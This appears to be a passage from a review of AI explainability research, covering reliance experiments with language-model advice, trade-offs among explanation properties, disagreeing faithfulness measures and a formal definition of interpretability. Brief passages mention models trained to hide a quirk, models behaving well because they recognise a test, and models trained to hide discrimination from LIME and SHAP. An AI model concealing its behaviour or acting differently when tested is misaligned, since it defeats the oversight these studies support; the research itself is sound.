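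These gains may not carry over to people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations from three models improved a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge matched the person's guess only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that AI predictors can bypass the explanation. A predictor that already knows how similar models tend to answer needs the explanation less than a person does.

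Explanations drawn from a model's internal activations have done worse on this kind of test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour from real conversations and found its causes by editing the prompts. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

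An AI predictor then judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with sparse autoencoders, or with two newer tools that describe activations in words, than with the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

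The same tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a quirk and the tools picked up a concept that was not in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so there is no such clue. Karvonen and colleagues accept that predicting the effect of an edit has little value in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. They use it as practice for questions that editing a prompt cannot answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test.

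## Trust: an experiment on used-car prices with AI advice

In the apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model but did not follow it more closely. Researchers use "trust" for both the attitude and the behaviour. The attitude is a person's belief that a system will do what they need, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. The behaviour, also called reliance, is whether the person follows the system's advice. The two do not always match. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

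People can trust a system too much or too little. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, users of early computer decision aids often followed clearly wrong advice, while operators who trusted their control systems too little contributed to accidents. Many researchers therefore aim for appropriate reliance, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) describe as following AI recommendations if and only if they are correct.

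This is a strict standard, because nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong. A loan officer who always follows a system that is right 95% of the time may be acting sensibly, but one decision in 20 will still count as overreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance. Strategy-graded reliance instead depends on whether following the advice was a good bet beforehand. Most experiments use outcome-graded reliance because it is easy to score.

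### What makes trust warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines trust as a person's belief that an AI model will keep to a "contract", where the person stands to lose if it doesn't. A contract is any expectation of specific behaviour, such as predicting accurately or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. Trust is therefore an attitude of the person and trustworthiness is a property of the model, and either can exist without the other.

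Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company builds an accurate model and gives it a polished interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse. That trust is unwarranted, even though the model is trustworthy.

Jacovi and Miller derive a test from this definition. Researchers measure people's trust in a model, change how trustworthy the model is, and measure their trust again. For example, the lender could ask loan officers to rate their trust in the network, replace the network with one that makes twice as many mistakes, and ask again after a month. If the average rating falls from 5.5 to 3.5 out of 7, the officers' trust depended at least partly on the network's quality. If it stays at 5.5, their trust depended on something else, perhaps the fluency of the explanations.

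Officers could pass this test by overriding the worse network more often, without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. Jacovi and Miller describe how an explanation could help with individual cases. If a model is right only half the time overall, an explanation might show that it is more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. Users would then know when to trust it, even though its overall accuracy had not changed.

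They also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. People can understand a model's reasoning and find that it matches what they consider good reasoning, or they can see the model do well in tests that resemble real use. Only the first requires knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows nothing about pneumonia could follow every step of a small decision tree for it and still not know whether to trust the tree.

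### Following and overriding advice about cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether explanations lead to more appropriate reliance on AI advice. They recruited 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars, excluding professional dealers. Participants judged whether the asking prices in German online listings were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings, with photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had independently determined the right answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for 12 of each person's 16 cars and wrong for four, but participants did not learn which.

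The experiment had a two-by-two design, with 60 people in each of the four groups. Half of the participants saw short explanations with the advice. Half of those who saw explanations, and half of those who didn't, also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. The table shows how often each group made the right decision. Since there were only two possible answers, this is the same as the rate of appropriate reliance.

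| | Overall advice only | Overall advice and separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| Explanations | 63.9% | 66.9% |

All four groups would have reached 75% accuracy if they had always followed the advice. Participants overrode it 30.5% of the time, and about two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes.

To see what the explanations did, combine the two groups in each row and separate right advice from wrong advice:

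| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The increase in following right advice was statistically significant, while the small drop in overriding wrong advice was not. Appropriate reliance combines the two rates, weighted by how often the advice is right:

Without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9% + 0.25 × 40.0% ≈ 62.4%

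With explanations: 0.75 × 74.6% + 0.25 × 37.7% ≈ 65.4%

The explanations improved decisions by about three percentage points, narrowly passing the test that Mishra and colleagues had registered in advance. But most of the gain came from participants agreeing with the AI more often. They followed right advice 4.7 points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often, which raised their overall agreement by about four points. If they had agreed with four more pieces of advice in every hundred, chosen at random, three of the four would have been right, for a net gain of two correct decisions. Participants may have gained the remaining point by getting better at telling right advice from wrong, but it could also be due to chance.

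The same change in behaviour could be harmful with a worse adviser. As an illustration, suppose that people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice at the same rates, but the advice was right only 25% of the time:

Without explanations: 0.25 × 69.9% + 0.75 × 40.0% ≈ 47.5%

With explanations: 0.25 × 74.6% + 0.75 × 37.7% ≈ 46.9%

Appropriate reliance would now fall slightly, though real users of such a poor system might notice its errors and change their behaviour. The fall also depends on the drop in overriding, which may be due to chance. If overriding had stayed at 40.0%, explanations would have improved decisions by about a point even with this system.

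Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best human-AI team. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often, even an explanation with no useful content, will tend to improve their decisions. The used-car experiment fits this pattern because the AI was right more often than any of the groups it advised.

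### When the two verdicts agreed

Mishra and colleagues had expected the separate verdicts to help most when they conflicted, because a participant would have a reason to look more closely if the photographs suggested that a price was reasonable and the specifications suggested that it was too high. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often when the conflict was hidden (46.2% of the time) as when they could see it (46.7%).

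Showing participants that the two verdicts agreed did change their decisions. When the verdicts matched, participants who saw them followed correct advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for those who did not see them. They also overrode wrong advice less often, 25.0% of the time compared with 37.5%. Agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had chosen listings so that the advice was correct 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so they could share errors.

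Across all the listings, showing participants the separate verdicts made them 4.9 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 6.1 points less likely to override wrong advice. At these rates, showing the verdicts would improve decisions only if the advice were right more than about 55% of the time. The explanations may have made it harder for participants to use conflicts between the verdicts, because each verdict's explanation covered only its own evidence and the researchers had kept any mention of conflict out of the explanation of the overall advice. Participants might have done better if they had been told why the photographs and specifications supported different verdicts, but the experiment did not test this.

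### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Language models usually justify their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these justifications affect reliance. They gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it linked to three sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

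| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own made people's reliance more appropriate, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

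The best display still depends on the AI's accuracy. When half of the AI's answers were wrong, people were right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and explanations. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, these figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%. Adding explanations would then help, because the benefit of agreeing with more right answers would outweigh the harm of agreeing with more wrong ones.

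People opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. More careful people may have been more likely to open a source, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues also note that their sources were real and mostly accurate, whereas AI systems sometimes cite sources that do not support their claims or do not exist.

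Some explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in the explanations for three of the 12 questions and were not randomly assigned, so those questions may also have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

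Visible contradictions are accidental, but an AI system can also be designed to give people reasons to doubt its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, which gave them a financial reason not to trust wrong answers. Each group had 25 people.

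| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues concluded that only the two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results do not clearly support this. People who saw the model's full working made just as many correct judgments as those who saw two-sided explanations. Compared with people who saw only the answer, they accepted far more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, but each group judged only about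 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point difference from the answer-only group could easily be chance.

The researchers also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups. The researchers nevertheless said that one-sided explanations and the model's working increased it.

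People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time and the model's full working helpful 56.5% of the time. When they found the full working helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged correctly 66.7% of the time, because most of those answers were wrong. People seem to have noticed when the working was bad.

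### Explanations that people can check

Fok argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. This would account for much of the evidence. People could spot the contradiction about Brazil with only a rough division, and they could check the law school explanations described earlier against the questions.

The used-car explanations were harder to check. Suppose the AI says a price is reasonable because the car has low mileage for its age. A buyer can confirm the mileage from the listing, but needs to know what similar cars sell for to judge whether the mileage justifies the price. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations described how the system had reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. Fok thinks that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. If so, better explanation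 methods will not solve the problem, though access to outside evidence might.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made such evidence easy to reach. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it takes to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false, and was wrong about half of them. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each judgment without leaving the page. They then chose whether to use the AI's judgment or do more research. One group saw explanations of the AI's judgment, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and a third saw the judgment and a percentage for its certainty, but no explanation.

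Participants used the AI's judgment 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, a much larger gap than in the other experiments. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to reliance. This may be because people had read the evidence, as 64% opened both documents for every claim. However, every group had the documents, so the experiment does not show how much they contributed. Participants could also choose to do more research instead of answering, which made caution easier.

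Explanations may have discouraged some checking. People without explanations opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

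They also separate suspecting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person may suspect an answer and not check it, or check it and miss the error. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only reliance, so it is often unclear which step failed. In their review, general warnings had weak and mixed effects. For example, warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much of its diagnostic advice they took. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail seemed more promising, probably because they give people an idea of what to check.

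### What ratings of trust can show

These experiments mainly concern behaviour. For trust as an attitude, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

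The narrow interval is only for the average correlation, and results vary widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Their figure for the size of those differences implies that the true correlation in most settings could lie anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38. Explanations might therefore be almost unrelated to trust in one setting and moderately related to it in another.

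The analysis itself also has problems. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies that did not report statistics, yet they count 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews. They do not explain how they obtained correlations from these. In some places they give the main result as 0.194, with a slightly different interval. The average is best read as a rough sign that the link is positive and weak.

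Even a precise correlation would not show whether the trust was warranted. If explanations raised trust in good and bad systems equally, the correlation would be positive, but the trust would not depend on the systems' quality. Testing for this requires varying that quality, as Jacovi and Miller propose. The four experiments with language models described above kept the AI's accuracy constant within each experiment, at 75% in the used-car experiment and 50% in the other three.

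Warren and colleagues compared people's ratings of trust with their behaviour. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to follow its advice more (a correlation of 0.425) and use the evidence less (−0.29). The first correlation is doubtful because the researchers also report a negative correlation within each of their three groups, which is hard to reconcile with a positive one overall. The second fits what participants wrote about their decisions, such as "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

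## Combining the properties of an explanation into one score

The apartment and used-car experiments each tested a few displays on one task, and it is unclear how far their results apply to other tasks. The table that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed would bring such results together, with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would show how well people performed that task with that method. For example, one cell might show how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30.

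With enough cells filled, standard software could search for a few hidden factors behind the results, much as a film service predicts ratings from viewers' past choices. Suppose, for illustration, that only brevity and detail matter. Each task has two numbers for how much it needs them, and each method has two for how much it offers. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the predicted performance:

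| | Short rule list (brevity 0.8, detail 0.2) | Full attribution (brevity 0.2, detail 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside decision (brevity 0.9, detail 0.1) | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Discrimination audit (brevity 0.1, detail 0.9) | 0.26 | 0.83 |

The first cell is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Someone with a new task could try two methods on it, work out the task's two numbers, and predict how every other method would do. The factors would have no names, so researchers would have to guess what each one meant and test the guess.

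Filling the table is expensive because each cell needs an experiment in a real application. With twenty tasks, fifteen methods and thirty people per cell, it would take 9,000 participants, many of them doctors or lawyers. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for shared collections of cases on which paid experts would assess methods, such as loan decisions that lawyers would check for discrimination. Meanwhile, they suggested testing likely factors in cheaper experiments with simplified tasks. These factors included the time available, the user's expertise, whether the user needs to understand the whole model or one decision, and how many pieces of information an explanation contains.

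Comparing properties of explanations instead of methods also saves effort. Subhash and colleagues surveyed the formulas that researchers use and sorted almost all of them into four groups: faithfulness, stability, complexity (the effort an explanation takes to follow) and homogeneity (whether a property such as faithfulness is equally good for different groups of people). If researchers know which properties a task needs, they can use a computer to screen out unsuitable explanations before recruiting participants. These needs vary by task. A loan applicant who acts on a list of suggested changes needs every item on it to work, while a scientist studying proteins may accept some false leads as long as the list leaves nothing out.

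### Minimising a weighted sum

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, turned properties into a way of producing explanations. Their method searches for the attribution numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · faithfulness loss + λ₂ · stability loss + λ₃ · smoothness loss + λ₄ · complexity loss

Each loss measures how far the explanations fall short on one property, and each weight λ sets how much that property counts. When the researcher has all the inputs in advance, the losses are:

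| Property | Loss, added up over all inputs | The loss is zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖² | attributions equal the model's slopes |
| Stability | ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² · Sₙₘ | similar inputs have the same explanation |
| Smoothness | (wₙᵢ − wₙⱼ)² · Tᵢⱼ | similar features of one input, such as neighbouring pixels, have the same attribution |
| Complexity | the absolute values of all the numbers in wₙ | every attribution is zero |

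Here wₙ lists the attributions for input xₙ, and ∇f(xₙ) lists how fast the model's output changes at xₙ as each feature increases. Sₙₘ is the similarity of inputs xₙ and xₘ, and Tᵢⱼ is the similarity of features i and j.

A model with one feature and two similar inputs is enough to see how the weights work. Suppose the model's slope is 2 at one input and 6 at the other, and call the two attributions a and b. With a weight of 1 on faithfulness and λ on stability, the method minimises

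(a − 2)² + (b − 6)² + λ(a − b)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives a + b = 8 and b − a = 4 / (1 + 2λ). With λ = 0, the attributions are the true slopes, 2 and 6. With λ = 0.5, they are 3 and 5, and the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. At that weight, the sum is higher both for the true slopes (0.5 × 16 = 8) and for two attributions of 4 (4 + 4 = 8). As λ grows, the attributions approach 4 and 4, which are perfectly stable but wrong about both inputs. If faithfulness had no weight, any two equal attributions would minimize the sum.

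Tadesse and colleagues state that no explanation can maximise all four properties unless the model is linear. A linear model removes the conflict between faithfulness and stability because its slopes are the same everywhere, but by their formulas the other conflicts remain. If a linear model has slopes of 2 and 6 for two features, the faithful explanation has a complexity loss of 2 + 6 = 8 at each input. An explanation of all zeros has no complexity loss, but its faithfulness loss is 2² + 6² = 40. All four losses can be zero only if the model always gives the same output.

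### Experiments on the trade-off

Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with four others, including LIME and SmoothGrad, on eight mathematical functions, such as cubic, periodic and exponential ones. SmoothGrad averages a model's slopes over random points near the input. On the cubic function, widening the neighbourhood around the input made SmoothGrad's explanations less faithful but no more stable. On the exponential function, it could make them both less faithful and less stable. Neither result fits the common assumption that a wider neighbourhood makes SmoothGrad's explanations more stable and less faithful.

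Algebra explains both results. The slope of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over random points around x with standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². Every explanation therefore moves away from the true slope by the same amount, and the differences between explanations don't change. For the exponential function, averaging multiplies every slope by the same number above 1, which also widens the differences. The upper limit on instability mentioned earlier doesn't help here because it depends on the model's steepest slope, and these functions get steeper without limit.

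The other two rivals did take several properties into account. One blends explanations from existing methods, so it can't do better than the best blend of those. The other uses a genetic algorithm, a search by random variation and selection, to find a set of good compromises, but the user can't ask for a particular one. The new method consistently reached the best trade-offs and let the researchers choose among them. Some of this success is to be expected, because the method minimises the same losses that the experiments used to score every method. The experiments had no human participants, so they show that the method can control the losses, but not whether this helps anyone.

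Real inputs often arrive one at a time, but the stability of one explanation depends on the explanations of its neighbours. For this case, Tadesse and colleagues proved a link to Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to noisy measurements. The measurements here are the model's slopes at a sample of inputs, and the fitted function gives explanations for new inputs. In a test on 1,000 photographs with a standard image classifier, the total loss of these explanations moved closer to the best achievable as the sample grew. The researchers list speed on large problems as a remaining limitation.

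### How weights change the ranking

Weights can also rank existing explanations. Suppose explanation A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for stability, while B scores 0.6 and 0.8, and higher is better.

| Weights | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness 0.7, stability 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness 0.3, stability 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

A scores higher with the first pair of weights and B with the second, although neither explanation has changed. The ranking reverses when the weight on faithfulness passes 4/7, or about 0.57. Someone who reports only the scores, 0.75 and 0.66, leaves out the weights that decided the ranking.

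The weights can also affect the content of an explanation. On the cubic function, Tadesse and colleagues compared their method's explanations at trade-off weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The most important feature was the same about 78% of the time. In the lender's case, a similar change of weight could give roughly one applicant in five a different main reason for the same refusal.

How much each property counts in the score also depends on units. If the lender expresses the probability of repayment as a percentage instead of a fraction, every slope becomes 100 times larger. The faithfulness, stability and smoothness losses grow 10,000-fold because they use squares, but the complexity loss grows only 100-fold. With the same weights, complexity would then count for a hundredth as much relative to the others. So giving each property a weight of 0.25 doesn't mean that all four matter equally.

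### Which properties helped people

Choosing sensible weights requires knowing what the user is trying to do. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested how much the best property depends on the task. They compared four kinds of attribution. The first was as faithful as possible. The other three were stable, sparse (with few non-zero numbers), or both, and were as faithful as those requirements allowed.

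The researchers first ran the experiment on simulated users, which were decision trees two levels deep, and used the results to predict how people would do. They then recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed checks that they had understood the instructions. The participants treated imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge. Each participant saw ten practice cases with correct answers and then judged 30 more, with one kind of explanation. The median number of people per condition was ten.

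| Task | Best in the simulation | Result for all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a doctor used a forbidden trait | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three |
| Decide whether a risk score rises or falls after a change | Stable | Stable beat sparse, but not the other two |
| Predict a diagnosis | Faithful and sparse, about equally | Faithful beat only the sparse and stable kind |
| Predict a diagnosis under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences |

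Faithful explanations helped in the first task, probably because the doctor's decision often depended only slightly on the forbidden trait, with an attribution of about 0.05, which a sparse explanation could round to zero. In the second task, the risk score followed a steady trend with small wiggles. A stable explanation gives that trend, while a faithful one gives the slope at one point, which may be downward even where a larger increase in the input would raise the score.

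The second result is harder to interpret because, according to their written notes, some participants with stable explanations did well by ignoring the explanations and working out the pattern from the practice cases. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that unchanging explanations may have been easier to ignore. If so, stability helped these participants partly by freeing their attention, which is a poor reason to prefer stable explanations in general.

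Of 17 differences the simulation predicted, 7 appeared among all participants and 13 among the better-performing half of each condition. The second figure deserves less weight because each half had about five people, and selecting them by score makes each group look more uniform than it was, so differences reach statistical significance too easily. The researchers also chose functions that put the properties in conflict and test cases likely to show an effect. Their study is good evidence that the best property can depend on the task, at least for checking a forbidden feature, but it is weak evidence of how often the choice matters in practice.

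Even a named task can be too vague to determine the weights. Tadesse and colleagues list detecting a model's biases as a task where smoothness matters more than faithfulness, but later in the same paper they write that it requires a more faithful explanation. The two statements rest on different experiments. "Detecting bias" might mean finding out whether gender affected one loan decision, or noticing that an image classifier relies on the background. A lender would have to specify which it meant before it could justify a set of weights.

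### When two formulas for one property disagree

A combined score also needs one formula for each property. Nofshin and colleagues, citing the survey by Subhash and colleagues, report over 100 formulas, including more than 23 for stability. Some stability formulas use the largest change in the explanation among nearby inputs, and others use the average change. Suppose one explanation stays the same for 99 of 100 neighbours and changes by 10 for the last, while another changes by 1 for all of them. The second explanation is more stable if we use the largest change (1 against 10), but the first is more stable if we use the average (0.1 against 1).

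Faithfulness has the same problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, built a model whose score is 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then judged three attributions by three common measures.

| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
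|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared gap between each attribution and the drop in the score when that feature is removed. For the second explanation it is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 25.5. Sufficiency is how far the score falls from 20 when only the two features with the highest attributions are kept. Comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those two features are removed. A different explanation scores best on each measure.

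They disagree because the features work in combination. Removing feature 1 from the full set lowers the score by 12 points, yet features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, while features 3 and 4 alone produce 6. The first explanation is therefore exactly right about removing single features but does badly when only its top two features are kept.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that all three measures test whether an explanation is accurate, but that a list of numbers doesn't specify what it should be accurate about. The list could be meant to predict what happens when each feature is removed, or to identify features that are enough to produce the output. The choice between these has to depend on the intended use, which may still leave other choices open. For example, the official guidance on American lenders' refusal notices allows several ways to select the main reasons. A lender may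 compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed or among all applicants.

Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for debt and 8 for payment history. If applicants who barely passed average 12 points on each, the applicant falls 7 points short on debt and 4 on payment history. If all applicants average 13 for debt and 20 for payment history, the applicant falls 8 points short on debt and 12 on payment history. Both comparisons use factors that the lender scored, but the first makes debt the main reason and the second makes it payment history.

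Measures that remove features must also replace them with something, such as a blank patch in an image or an average income. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects which attribution method ranks highest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure is often ranked lowest by another, and recommends reporting several measures along with their disagreements. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) likewise uses four measures of faithfulness to compare explanations for men and women.

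### High scores for bad models

The four losses in Tadesse and colleagues' sum compare the explanation with the model or with other explanations. None of them uses the true outcomes, so the sum doesn't measure whether the model is right. If a lender's model refused every applicant, its slopes would be zero everywhere, and an explanation of all zeros would get the best possible result on every loss. Trust based on that result would fail Jacovi and Miller's test, because the score can stay the same when the model gets worse.

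Fairness is missing for a similar reason. The explanation of the lender's income rule is exact, short and the same for everyone, but the rule still fails equal opportunity. An average score can also hide the gaps in faithfulness between groups that Balagopalan and colleagues measured. Subhash and colleagues note that closing such gaps can lower the average, so fairness between groups is another trade-off.

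A company might also aim for a harmless-looking explanation. Datta and colleagues report that people can train a model to hide its discrimination from LIME and SHAP. A faithfulness measure that tests the model on similarly altered inputs could also miss the deception. Datta and colleagues worry more broadly that using a mathematical stand-in for a value gives the impression that someone has taken care of the value itself. Tadesse and colleagues describe explanations as a means to fairness, safety and trust, and offer their method as a way to fit an explanation to its purpose. They don't claim that the method takes care of those values.

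### Why scores are still useful

Even if they never compute a score, people who use LIME or SmoothGrad accept some balance between faithfulness and stability, usually without knowing what it is. If they state that faithfulness has a weight of 0.7, others can ask why it counts for more than twice as much as stability, and check whether the conclusion holds under other weights. In the example above, A stays ahead at any faithfulness weight above 0.57. If A had been better on both properties, it would have come first whatever the weights.

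Writing a procedure as a formula can also expose the choices in it, even when nobody presented the procedure as a score. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for selecting the reasons in refusal notices. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their scores among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to ranking possible notices by a particular measure of faithfulness. An auditor can then ask the bank to justify each part of that measure, including the choice of reference profile.

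Scores can also make the table of tasks and methods cheaper to fill. In the experiment with aliens, the simulated users missed many details of how people behaved, but people never did significantly better with an explanation that the simulation had ranked lower. Researchers could use such simulations to drop unpromising explanations and spend their participant budget on the few that remain.

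## A formal definition: the model and its user reach the same answers

The scores described above rate explanations, but none of them settles whether a model is interpretable in the first place. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, proposed a formal test for this. A model is interpretable to a user if the two reach the same answers, given a translation from the model's terms into the user's. In symbols, this must hold for every input x:

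τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Here m is the model, h is the user's reasoning and τ is the translation. On the left, we run the model and translate its output. On the right, we translate the input and let the user work out the answer.

Their example is an unknown function that takes two features of a picture and outputs 0 or 1. The pictures show the digits zero and one, and some are red.

| Picture | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
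|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we translate X₁ as "one", X₂ as "red" and Y as "even". For the second picture, we can run the function, get Y = 1 and translate that as "even". Or we can translate the features first, as "not a one, not red", and reason that the digit must be a zero, which is even. Both methods give the same answer for all three pictures. If we had translated Y as "odd", they would disagree on all three.

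The idea comes from logic, where one theory is interpretable in another if some translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second.

### Different users, different answers

Barbiero and colleagues point out that any function is interpretable in principle, since some translation and some way of reasoning will always match it. Users differ in whether they can reason in that way. In a 2026 follow-up paper, Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can only add up weighted features and a researcher who can also use a function that changes slope. The model computes a version of XOR, the function from the circuit experiments.

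Suppose the model's score is −2 with both inputs off, 2 with only one on, and −2 with both on. In any weighted sum, the scores for "both off" and "both on" add up to the same total as the scores for the two single inputs, because each total includes each weight once. Here the totals are −4 and 4, so no weights will let the student match the model. The researcher can match it exactly by subtracting a correction when both inputs are on.

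Interpretability also comes in degrees. A model is partially interpretable to a user if the two reach the same answers on only some inputs. Experiments that ask people to guess a model's output measure this agreement on a sample of cases.

A user can pass the test for the wrong reasons, for example by predicting the lender's refusals from postcodes. An earlier formal definition, in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021), also requires the intermediate results of the two systems to match within a chosen tolerance.

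Some post-hoc explanations work by fitting a simpler model to the original. This makes the test harder to pass, because the simpler model has to match the original and the user has to match the simpler model. If each pair agrees on 90% of cases, the user and the original model may agree on as few as 80%.

### Checking every case

To be sure that a model is fully interpretable to someone, we would have to check that the person and the model reach the same answer on every possible input. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images of 10 × 10 black or white pixels, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion checks per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

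This number is about 10⁵⁰ times smaller than the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, although both papers describe it as larger. Their claim would need at least 266 pixels to be true. But 10³⁰ checks are still far too many, and agreement on a sample does not guarantee agreement on the rest.

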